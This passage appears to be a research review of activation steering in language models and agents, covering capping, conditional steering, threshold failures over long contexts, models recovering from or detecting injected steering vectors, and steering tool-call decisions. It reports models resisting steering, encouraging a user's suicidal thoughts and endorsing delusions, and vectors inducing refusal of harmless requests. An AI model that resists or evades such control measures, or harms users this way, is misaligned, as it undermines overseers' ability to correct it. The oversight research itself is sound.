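*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that real coding sessions can change how a model answers unrelated questions. This is less reassuring for agents, which do a lot of coding, than the earlier finding about coding. The researchers collected 57 sessions that developers had recorded with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At various points they copied the transcript, added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that typically said it had no preferences after filler might answer "Python" after a coding session.

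A 0-to-3 scale measured how closely answers matched the usual assistant style. After the real transcript of one 9,643-step agent session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower. Among the models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by 0.01. The shift appeared early and did not grow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it at the first step, and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, it was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, and compaction made almost no difference.

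The two studies measured different things. Stating a favourite language is harmless. The size of the shift also depends heavily on the judge model, and for the main model in the 57-session test, five judges disagreed even about whether the average shift was positive or negative. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an agent stays in its default persona just because it is coding.

### Capping the projection

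To keep a model near its default persona, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the projection, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v̂ × min(ρ − τ, 0)

Here v̂ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the minimum. If ρ is above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes; if it is below, the formula raises ρ to exactly τ. This is the target rule with the target placed at the threshold, so with a threshold of 0 the token at −1 moves to 0. It makes the smallest change of the three corrections, which may be why the team had to apply it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 simultaneously.

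They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-playing data. They report that the average default reply also has a projection near this value, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary tokens slightly as well as limiting large departures.

The main test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigns the model a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, the three models gave harmful replies 65–88% of the time. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so a new set of prompts might show a smaller reduction.

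The evidence on longer conversations consists of a few case studies. The team replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but with capping switched on. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it treated them as a sign of serious distress and suggested that the user talk to other people. In another, capping led Qwen to hedge instead of endorsing a user's delusions about an awakened AI. Nobody has yet measured how the effect of capping changes over hundreds of steps. The three models tested were also neither frontier models nor trained to reason.

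### Conditional steering

The rules so far read and correct the same direction. Conditional activation steering uses one direction to decide whether to steer and another to do the steering. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*:

h′ = h + f × αv

The switch f is 1 if the activation is similar enough to a condition vector, for instance one built from harmful prompts, and 0 otherwise. With a refusal vector as v, the small model Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B refused 90.7% of harmful prompts, up from 45.8%, but only 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 0%. Without the switch, a refusal vector raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

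In long runs, it matters how long steering stays on once it is triggered. Lee and colleagues write that either the input or the text generated so far can meet the condition, and that their method then adds the vector on every later pass through the model. A reply that turns harmful halfway through can therefore still trigger steering, but a false alarm early in a reply would affect the rest of it. In an agent, the effect of a false alarm would also depend on whether the software turns steering off between steps.

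Later methods control steering more finely. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies the steering strength with the output of a trained probe instead of just switching steering on or off. *GAPS* (2026) turns steering on or off separately for each neuron at every generation step.

### When the threshold no longer fits

All of these methods rely on a threshold or a probe fitted to particular data, usually short exchanges. Activations late in a run may differ from those in that data.

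A threshold can be wrong even for short inputs. The target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points because ordinary exam questions, which involve neither honesty nor dishonesty, projected below the honesty threshold. The rule treated them as dishonest and moved them to its distant target. Reflection moved them less and lowered the score by about 3 points. The threshold had been fitted only to honest and dishonest replies, not to neutral text. Much of an agent's context is neutral text, such as file listings and error messages.

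A threshold set on short inputs can also fail on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes don't steer the model, but steering that depends on a threshold can have the same problem. Their thresholds were set on short prompts and then used on prompts padded with up to a million tokens of code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because the harmless code diluted the signal. A version that took the peak of a moving average missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.0% of harmless short ones.

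A rule that checks each token separately avoids the dilution, but like the peak-based probe, it has more chances to be wrong as the text grows. If 1% of harmless tokens fall below the threshold, a run of 100,000 harmless tokens triggers 1,000 needless corrections, and each can alter the text that follows.

Projections can also change as a conversation gets longer. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tracked a direction for playing the user in conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The projection fell as turns accumulated, under all four prompts tested. A method that steers whenever the projection drops below a fixed threshold would therefore make more and more corrections. These would be useful if the model were leaving its role, but harmful if long contexts lowered the projection while the model stayed in role.

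Developers can reduce these errors by fitting the threshold to long inputs. When Kramár and colleagues trained another type of probe on long prompts, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. For an agent, the equivalent would be to collect activations from late in real runs.

A threshold rule can also fail because the direction changes meaning, which better data for setting the threshold would not fix. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then had the model read a scripted conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. On questions about chakras, the direction reversed: false answers projected further towards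 "factual" than true ones. Basic science questions were mostly unaffected. A threshold rule that used this direction could leave the false answers alone and intervene on the true ones.

The team also tested steering directly, using a related direction that they read just before the model answers. With no prior conversation, steering along this direction pushed the model towards answering yes. After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed it towards no. After a conversation about whether the model is conscious, the effect was roughly the same as with no prior conversation. The team tested too few conversations to show how common such reversals are, or whether ordinary agent work causes them. The shifts in representation were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4B version, so tests on small models could miss the problem.

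Some steering directions still work after large changes to the model. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data until it misbehaved broadly, which lowered its MASK honesty score from 56% to 46%. The honesty vector from the original model still raised the score to 79% with the target rule and 75% with reflection. Steering reduced the rate of misaligned answers on other questions only by about half at best, from 41% to 21%. A direction that works after the weights change is not guaranteed to work over a long context.

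Even a direction that keeps its meaning may not control the behaviour that matters. Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the style shift in Qwen3-32B by adding the Assistant Axis at layer 32. As they increased the steering strength, the projection returned towards its default value, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points instead of recovering. A short written reminder in the conversation restored the usual style in nearly all the models they tried it on. They tested only four strengths of an added vector, did not check fluency separately, and did not try capping, which Lu and colleagues apply at later layers in the same model. The result still shows a risk for any method that corrects the same projection it monitors, because the correction makes the reading normal regardless of what the model then writes.

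One proposed safeguard is to steer less when a prompt is unlike the examples used to build the steering vector. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares the activation at the end of the prompt with those examples. It weakens steering when few of them are similar and switches it off when the prompt is further from them than any reference example is. This avoids applying the vector where it may not fit, but it also leaves the model unsteered in the least familiar situations. When a model works unattended, the software would then need some other response, such as pausing the run until a person reviews it.

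## Models that notice or recover from steering

Steering can also lose its effect because the model returns to its task while the vector is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. It was rare in their tests, where the most resistant of five models recovered in 3.8% of its answers. They tested only single answers. The effect over a long run would depend on what triggers a recovery and how long the recovery lasts.

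### Recovery in the middle of an answer

The team asked each model 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability. As the model answered, they steered it toward an unrelated subject by adding a vector at every generated token. The vectors came from sparse autoencoders, and each represented one feature, such as culinary terms. The team excluded features that the question would activate. They also excluded abstract features, because models have trouble recognising steering toward them as abnormal. They set the steering strength separately for each feature so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average.

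A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, looked for explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right" and scored each attempt. An answer counted as a recovery if it contained a restart and the last attempt scored higher than the first. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered with a vector for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. Its score rose from 0 to 75, though the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

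When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and recovered in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Llama-3.3-70B recovered at a similar rate (3.6%) when steered with vectors built from Wikipedia articles, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

Only one of the five models showed much resistance, and it also differs from the others in training, so the results are weak evidence that larger models resist more. The team steered that model about 41% of the way through its layers, partly because recoveries were easier to interpret there. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at 59%, which leaves fewer layers to counteract the vector. Steering depth is probably not the whole explanation, since Gemma-2-27B rarely recovered when steered at 48%.

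The count also misses answers that gradually return to the question without any remark on the change. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge for these gradual recoveries but dropped it because answers it rated 8 or more out of 10 averaged only 3.3 from a human. Recoveries were most common at steering strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Stronger steering made the text repetitive, and weaker steering did little to pull answers off topic.

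### What triggers a restart

To find features involved in recovery, the team compared how Llama's features responded to questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions, and picked out 26. Setting these to zero during steering cut recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity left the rate at 4.2%. The 26 features contribute, but most recoveries happened without them. They are a mixed group, and about half respond more to on-topic text than to off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing them lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three answers out of 240.

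Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The restarts were no more likely to help, as about half did with or without the prompt. Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also made restarts more frequent but no more likely to help.

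The strange text a model has written is evidently enough to trigger a restart, even if the model can't detect the steering vector, and an active vector makes recovery harder. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones.

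It is less clear why the answer stays on topic after a restart. With the vector still active, continuations averaged 8.7 points with no prior text, 30.4 after a clean on-topic passage, and 54.5 in the real text that followed a correction. The team concludes that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. However, the real corrections came from answers selected because they had improved, and the other continuations were not selected this way, so selection could account for some of the remaining gap.

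### Can a model tell that it is being steered?

Other researchers have asked models whether something has altered their activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that an experimenter might inject a "thought", added a vector for a word such as "dust", and asked whether they noticed one. A model succeeded if it reported the injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on open-weight models.

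*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) steered a model only while it read an earlier exchange, then switched the vector off and asked the model whether it had been steered. The text of the exchange was fixed, so the model could detect the steering only through its KV cache. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models to detect injected vectors and tested them on new concepts.

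| Test | Detected when steered | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, best layer and strength | about 20% (and named the concept) | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Same model with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Same model, given a text on how introspection could work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
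| Fonseca Rivera and Africa: seven models after training | 43–96% | 0% |

Before training, the seven models in the last row detected at most 8% of injections. The other rows also suggest that models hold more information about steering than they normally report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this underreporting in Gemma3-27B to features that make "no" the default answer. An injected vector activates many weaker features that suppress these "no" features. When the researchers restored the "no" features to their unsteered values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, signs of a "yes" appeared in the later layers but faded in the last two or three.

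Prompting does not reliably elicit this information. The prompt text that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, a question an agent would not normally get during a task, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Some apparent detection is also a tendency to answer "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests small models for this with questions whose answer is no, such as whether the moon is made of cheese, and attributes their apparent detection to a general bias toward "yes". Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such bias. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided yes-or-no questions by asking models which of ten tokens the researchers had altered. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters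 chose correctly 44–66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On unaltered text, they correctly answered "none" 63–89% of the time. These figures are close to a best case because the team kept only the concepts that models had located best in earlier trials.

Tests with stricter controls found almost no evidence that models notice steering. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that their reports distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than guessing. A simple classifier applied to the activations of two of these models made the same distinction correctly 75% of the time for one and 96% for the other.

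In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) kept a vector for pain active while models answered questions about their own state, which is closer to how developers use steering. Models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at roughly the strength used in earlier work on that vector. Yet an unsteered model could recognise injected emotions by reading the steered answers. In a long run, a model's own transcript may therefore be better evidence of steering than its reports about its activations.

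A model can detect a steering vector and still be steered by it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models toward wrong answers to factual questions. The models they had trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The trained Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of injections but gave the intended wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the original. Part of the difference arose because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training had also weakened the models in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how a model with a natural ability to detect steering would respond.

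### The prediction that steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that the usable range of strengths for single-vector steering will shrink, perhaps to nothing, as models get better at understanding text they have already written. A vector must be strong enough that the model doesn't recover, but weak enough that it doesn't damage the output. The post cites the recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B and the evidence that models can sometimes detect steering.

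The post compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people usually find unpleasant but do not act on. It compares strong steering to obsessive-compulsive disorder or a delusion, which changes behaviour but makes the person less effective. The post also suggests that resistance to steering could develop as quickly as models' ability to recognise tests, which went from first signs to a serious problem for evaluators in about a year and a half.

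The author also ran a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of different sizes, asking them what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering them toward "owl". Five simple coding problems tested whether the steered models still worked properly. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while still coding reasonably well, but the largest ones became incoherent before they said "owl". On two further questions, tried only on the three smallest models, larger models again had a narrower range of steering strengths that changed the answer without doing too much damage.

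Several replies objected that this was the crudest form of steering and that better methods could keep working as models improve. The author answered that safety would then depend on continually finding new methods. One commenter reported testing a different method on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and seeing no clear decline. Another questioned the comparison with people, arguing that chemical signals in the brain resemble steering vectors and affect people strongly.

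The author conceded that planting a specific false fact may be unusually hard. Larger models may store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which would make the facts harder to override even if the models do not monitor themselves. If so, the Gemma result would be less relevant to steering for honesty or caution, which does not require the model to state a falsehood.

Other evidence on model size is mixed. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering had less effect in larger Llama 2 models, and suggests that their additional computation outweighs the vector's effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), however, reports that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion.

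Anthropic evidently expected steering to have some effect on a much more capable model. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, the company announced that it would steer Fable 5 in a narrow set of cases without telling users when it did so, then switched within 48 hours to visibly handing such requests to a weaker model. Researchers have measured occasional recovery in one 70B model and a narrowing range in one small experiment, but the claim that steering will soon fail on frontier models is still a prediction.

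### Does a longer run give more chances to recover?

No study appears to have tested recovery from steering over an agent run. If each reply had an independent 3.8% chance of recovery, a 20-reply run would have a 54% chance of at least one. At the 14.8% rate seen with the self-check prompt, that chance would be 96%. The higher rate is relevant because developers often tell agents to check their own work. The chances are not actually independent, since some vectors provoke restarts far more often than others.

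However, a model that recovers once may still be steered in later replies. If the vector affects the next reply again, the control loses about 4% of replies at step 200, as it did at step 1, and its persistence ratio stays near 1. If each recovery were permanent, only 46% of runs would still be under the vector's influence after 20 replies. The jump from 8.7 to 30.4 points after a clean passage suggests that on-topic text gives some lasting protection against steering, at least within an answer. An agent's context keeps gaining such text from tool results, which are not generated under steering. It also gains text that the model wrote while steered, which may have the opposite effect.

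Existing multi-turn tests show no sign that models generally escape steering. Herbster and colleagues steered the same Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty for five turns and compassion for ten, and the effect lasted. Their vectors suited the conversation, whereas McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete subjects unrelated to the question. McKenzie and colleagues give politely rejecting a user's request as an example of a feature too abstract for their test, and a safety vector might encourage something similar. A model may be less likely to correct a polite refusal than a digression about body positions.

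An experimenter could measure how long recovery lasts by copying an agent's transcript just after a correction and continuing it twice with the steering vector on, once with the corrective text left in and once with it removed. If the agent stayed on task for many more steps with the text left in, recoveries would build up over a run.

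## Steering vectors in tool-using agents

Most of the steering tests described so far took place in chat. An agent's format rules, tool descriptions and tool results can change a vector's effect even early in a run. Few experiments have steered agents, and most of those stopped after a few turns.

### Why the same strength can have a different effect

A steering vector shifts a model's behavior, so the result depends on what the model would have done without it. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, measured how much an agent's prompt changes that baseline in Qwen3-8B. They gave the model coding tasks and recorded the probability that its reply would open with a tool call. The prompt contained the request, a description of the model's role, descriptions of the tools, and a template for writing tool calls. Some requests were neutral, while others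 asked the model only to discuss or explore the code.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 85% | 0.4% |
| No tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Template only | 100% | 99.5% |
| No template | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The template creates the tendency to call tools, and the tool descriptions make it depend on what the user asks.

The same steering vector can look weak under one prompt and powerful under another. Suppose a vector adds 3 to the log-odds of a tool call, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a request to discuss code, this would raise the probability from 0.4% to about 7% under the full prompt, but from 41% to about 93% without the tool descriptions. In a real model, the amount added can also differ between prompts, because the layers after the vector process different text.

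### Half-effect strength

Pinto put the same requests in the short chat and ReAct prompts described earlier. The agent's dummy tools always returned the same values, so tool failures could not affect the comparison. Each case used 200 requests and at least five steering strengths in both settings. At every strength, Pinto also tried at least five random vectors of the same length, to check that any effect came from the steering vector's direction and not just from disturbing the model.

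One of the vectors makes models refuse harmless requests. It is the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. As its strength increases, the refusal rate rises along an S-shaped curve. Pinto fitted a curve for each setting, counting a reply only if it was both a refusal and coherent, and took the curve's midpoint m. This is the half-effect strength, the strength that produces half of the maximum effect. The change of setting can then be expressed as a difference or a ratio:

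Δ = m(agent) − m(chat)

r = m(agent) / m(chat)

The ratio is better for comparing models because one unit of strength is a much larger push in some models than in others.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the half-effect strength fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent, so the agent needed only 62% of the chat strength. The agent also needed 62% on Gemma-3-12B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the half-effect strength rose from 4.84 to 5.85, or 121% of the chat strength. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. The Llama increase is the least certain of the three shifts because of the stricter fitting rule mentioned earlier and because its size cannot be determined from the data.

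A developer who used the chat setting for the agent would therefore steer Qwen2.5-7B much harder than intended and might steer Llama too weakly. The developer could not have predicted from the chat results which model would have which problem.

### Why one strength is not enough

On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler ratio described earlier, which divides the agent's effect by the chat effect at one strength, ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on the strength. The vector therefore seems to lose nearly all its effect in an agent at one setting and to work slightly better than in chat at another.

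The S-shaped curves explain the spread, because the same shift along the strength axis produces different ratios at different strengths. In an illustrative case, the chat and agent curves have Llama's midpoints of 4.84 and 5.85, and each climbs from 10% to 90% of its maximum over about 1.3 units of strength. At a strength of 5, the chat curve has reached 63% of its maximum and the agent curve 6%, an agent-to-chat ratio of about 0.09. At a strength of 8, both have levelled off and the ratio is 1.

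The ratio does not even show which way the half-effect strength shifted. Pinto compared Llama, one pair of strengths at a time, with the cases in which the agent needed less strength. In 9 of 80 comparisons, the ratios were statistically indistinguishable even though the half-effect strengths had shifted in opposite directions.

This weakens the main result of the study's first version, which gave each model a single ratio for a vector that suppresses refusals, from 0.43 on Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 on Gemma-2-9B. Those ratios came from narrow ranges of strength, often two values about 10% apart. In the revised version, shifting the curve along the strength axis described the change of setting better than changing its height in all five cases tested, and in four of the five after Pinto removed the highest strengths. The curves also differ somewhat in shape, so the half-effect strength describes their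 middle better than their ends.

### Looking for the cause

Nearly all of the change seems to come from the format rules. In the first version, Pinto built up the agent prompt one part at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, using the vector that suppresses refusals. Adding the ReAct format rules accounted for nearly all of the difference between chat and agent, while the role description, tool descriptions and tool results each made no clear difference. That analysis relied on the ratio at one strength, but a later analysis of Gemma data using half-effect strengths also pointed to the format rules. If this holds more generally, much of the change from chat to agent happens before the first tool call.

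Several simpler explanations did not fit:

- **Longer activations.** If activations are longer in the agent setting, a fixed vector is a smaller relative push. Pinto rejects this explanation because a change of scale should shift every model in the same direction, and Llama moved the opposite way from the others. The argument therefore leans on the least certain result.
- **A head start.** Activations in one setting might already point partly along the refusal direction before any steering. Pinto measured this overlap and found that it did not account for the shifts.
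- **Uneven delivery.** The same strength might move later activations further in one setting than in the other. Correcting for this reversed none of the shifts, but Pinto could check only three cases on two models.
- **More tokens to steer.** An agent run contains extra tokens at which the software adds the vector. When Pinto steered matching parts of both runs, the shift kept its direction, and the extra tokens explained only a minority of it.

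The agents re-encoded the transcript at every turn, so build-up in the KV cache could not have caused the shifts. Pinto also tried to measure the effect of reusing the cache, with 7,400 runs that reused it and 7,400 that did not. Pinto did not score the comparison because one set of runs covered 199 of the test requests and the other 200, and the rules fixed in advance required the two sets to match exactly.

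Pinto tried to predict the shift without a full set of agent runs, using how the vector changed the model's next-token predictions before any text was generated. On four models, each predicted from the other three, the forecast missed the shift by 0.28 units of strength on average, compared with 9.39 for guessing the average shift. The forecast got the direction right for all four, but so would a rule that always predicted a fall, because the half-effect strength fell in every model. Pinto then registered a forecast for a new model before running it, and the forecast failed both of the tests set for it. For now, developers have to measure the half-effect strength in the agent itself, separately for each model.

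### A changed setting, not a long run

The agents in this study had short prompts and at most a few turns. At the half-effect strength, at least 73% of Llama's runs reached five turns, but in another usable case this could be confirmed for only 4% of runs. The results show how a vector from chat affects an agent's first steps, but they give no information about step 200.

The results are also limited to models with 12 billion parameters or fewer and to artificial tools. Only the chat prompt included an instruction encouraging the model to comply, so the two settings differed in more than the agent format. At high steering strengths, the models increasingly failed to follow the ReAct format, which makes that end of each agent curve less reliable.

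Two further experiments from the first version show when steering takes effect in a short run. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering throughout the run changed the refusal rate by 47.5 percentage points. Steering only until the first tool result arrived changed it by 42.0 points, and steering only afterwards had no effect. The model had evidently decided whether to refuse in its first written thought, so later steering came too late to change that decision. A longer task would keep requiring new decisions, which steering after the first tool result could affect.

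Steering only the prompt was not enough to sustain the effect either. On 40 requests, Pinto copied the activations of the whole steered prompt into an unsteered run and let the model continue without the vector. The effect was 2.5 points, compared with 50 when steering stayed on. For this vector, at least, a developer cannot steer only the opening prompt and expect the effect to last.

### One tendency to act

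Even at the right strength, a vector can change behaviour the developer did not mean to change. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five traits that matter in agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

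For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring out more or less of it. A sparse autoencoder broke the resulting activations down into features, and a linear probe learned which features separated the two kinds of prompt. Yap then converted the probe's weights w back into a direction in the residual stream, using the autoencoder's decoder matrix W:

v = Wᵀw

The tests covered 50 scenarios of up to five turns, with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user questions. Without steering, the model asked the user 1.04 questions per scenario and made 0.30 other tool calls. With the autonomy vector at a strength of 2, it asked 0.12 questions and made 2.10 other calls. At a strength of 5, it asked no questions and made no other tool calls.

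The other vectors also made the model ask less. Even the deference vector did so, although it was meant to make the model follow instructions more literally and challenge them less. That may not be a contradiction, since a model that takes instructions literally could see less reason to ask. The vectors differed more in what the model did instead:

| Steering | Asks user | Web search | Runs code | Files | Total calls |
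|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 67 |
| Autonomy | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% | 111 |
| Tool use | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% | 213 |
| Deference | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% | 87 |

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly shift the same tendency, to act independently instead of asking. The evidence is good for the three vectors in the table and weaker for persistence and risk-taking. Yap scored a scenario as autonomous if the model asked no questions, so a model that did nothing got the full score. The persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly produced this kind of inaction. They had the largest effects on the autonomy score but did not clearly increase the number of other tool calls.

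The overlap is still a risk for developers, because a vector added to make an agent use its tools more also made it stop checking with the user. Comparing the vectors beforehand would not have revealed this, since they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. A probe that predicted a trait well also didn't guarantee a useful vector. At the same layer, the probes for tool use and risk-taking predicted their traits about equally well (R² of 0.79 and 0.80), but the tool-use vector changed what the model did, while the risk-taking vector mainly stopped it from acting.

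The autonomy vector's effect also depended on when Yap applied it. Adding it only to the tokens the model generated had no detectable effect. Adding it only while the model processed its prompt raised the number of tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 1.16, a little under half of the increase from steering throughout. Yap suggests that processing the prompt determines whether the model acts or asks, and that the recurrent layers then carry this result forward. Three quarters of the model's layers are recurrent, meaning they pass on a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention.

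Pinto tested the steered prompt on Qwen2.5-7B, which has no such layers, and got the opposite result, but the behaviour and the vector also differed. Herbster and colleagues, using an ordinary transformer, also got much stronger effects when they steered the prompt as well as the reply. An agent's software could easily steer only the generated tokens, and these results suggest that some vectors would then have very little effect.

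### Vectors for tool calls

Gong and colleagues looked for a vector that controls whether a model calls a tool or replies in text. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Qwen3-8B called a tool for requests with verbs like "write" and replied in text for those with verbs like "discuss". The vector is the average difference between the model's layer 24 activations for the two kinds of request, taken at the last token of the prompt. They added or subtracted it only at that token.

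They then applied it to decisions in recorded runs from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. These were telecom tasks with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 available tools.

| Where the vector was applied | Calls prevented by subtracting it | Text replies turned into calls by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| New coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email requests | 100% | 100% |
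| Decisions in τ²-Bench runs | 37% | 70% |

A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the τ²-Bench decisions, so the steering vector's direction still matters deep in a run. But the steering vector controlled far fewer decisions there than in the short prompts. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because the team had adjusted the vector's length for the web, database and email requests but not for τ²-Bench.

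The vector still affected the output in the τ²-Bench runs, despite the lower success rate. Adding it raised the model's score for opening a tool call by 19.4, compared with 7.4 on the coding requests. But the model's text replies in the τ²-Bench runs probably started with a much lower score. As in the log-odds calculation above, the same or even a larger increase can have less visible effect from a different starting point.

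Length alone may not be the cause, because the τ²-Bench runs also differed from the coding requests in subject, tools and history, and the study does not compare early decisions with late ones in the same run. Across seven models, each with its own vector, the average success rate in τ²-Bench ranged from 48% to 85%. Granite-3.3-8B was easier to steer there (70%) than on the short web, database and email requests (43%). The study changed only one decision at a time and did not test whether the agent would call the tool correctly or whether the rest of the task would go better.

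Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, aimed to cut unnecessary tool calls and measured the effect on the models' answers. They had models begin each part of their work with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". They steered only just before the model wrote a heading, using a vector that pointed from the tool's heading towards "Reasoning". The tests covered maths problems, questions that need up-to-date information, and vague requests where the model has to ask the user for missing details.

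| Model and task | Tool calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51% → 48% |
| Mistral-Small, maths | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76% → 65% |
| Mistral-Small, up-to-date information | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
| Mistral-Nemo, up-to-date information | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |

In maths, Llama-3.1-8B lost little accuracy when it stopped running code, so most of its code calls were probably unnecessary. The models lost more accuracy on questions about up-to-date information, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the models no longer making searches they needed. But Mistral-Nemo searched as often as before and still lost 12 points, so missing searches cannot be the whole explanation. Steering must either have moved its searches to the wrong questions or damaged something other than the decision to search.

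The opposite intervention, removing the vector's direction from the activations, also appeared to cause wider damage. Tool use went up, but accuracy fell in all five models on both kinds of question. On the vague requests, steering Llama-3.1-8B away from asking the user questions lowered the higher of its two scores for recovering missing details from 55 to 16. A monitor that counted only tool calls would have recorded the steering as a success in most of these tests.

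### Household tasks of up to 50 steps

The longest steered agent runs come from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*. They tried to make agents better at tasks by storing past experience as vectors instead of written advice. Agents had up to 50 turns in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house where they do tasks like heating some food and putting it away. They had up to 15 to 30 turns in the other three benchmarks, which cover online shopping, school science experiments and moving around a grid.

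The agent first attempted each training task 16 times. The team then built two kinds of contrast from these attempts. One compares the final activations of successful and failed attempts. The other can be built from a failed attempt alone, by comparing its useful steps with those in which the agent repeated itself or triggered an error message.

For each new task, the system finds the eight most similar past tasks, pools their contrasts and uses the main direction along which they vary as the steering vector. If the similar tasks took more than 1.5 times as many steps as average, it uses the comparison within failed attempts; otherwise, it uses the comparison between attempts. The system applies the same vector to three neighbouring layers at every generated token until the task ends.

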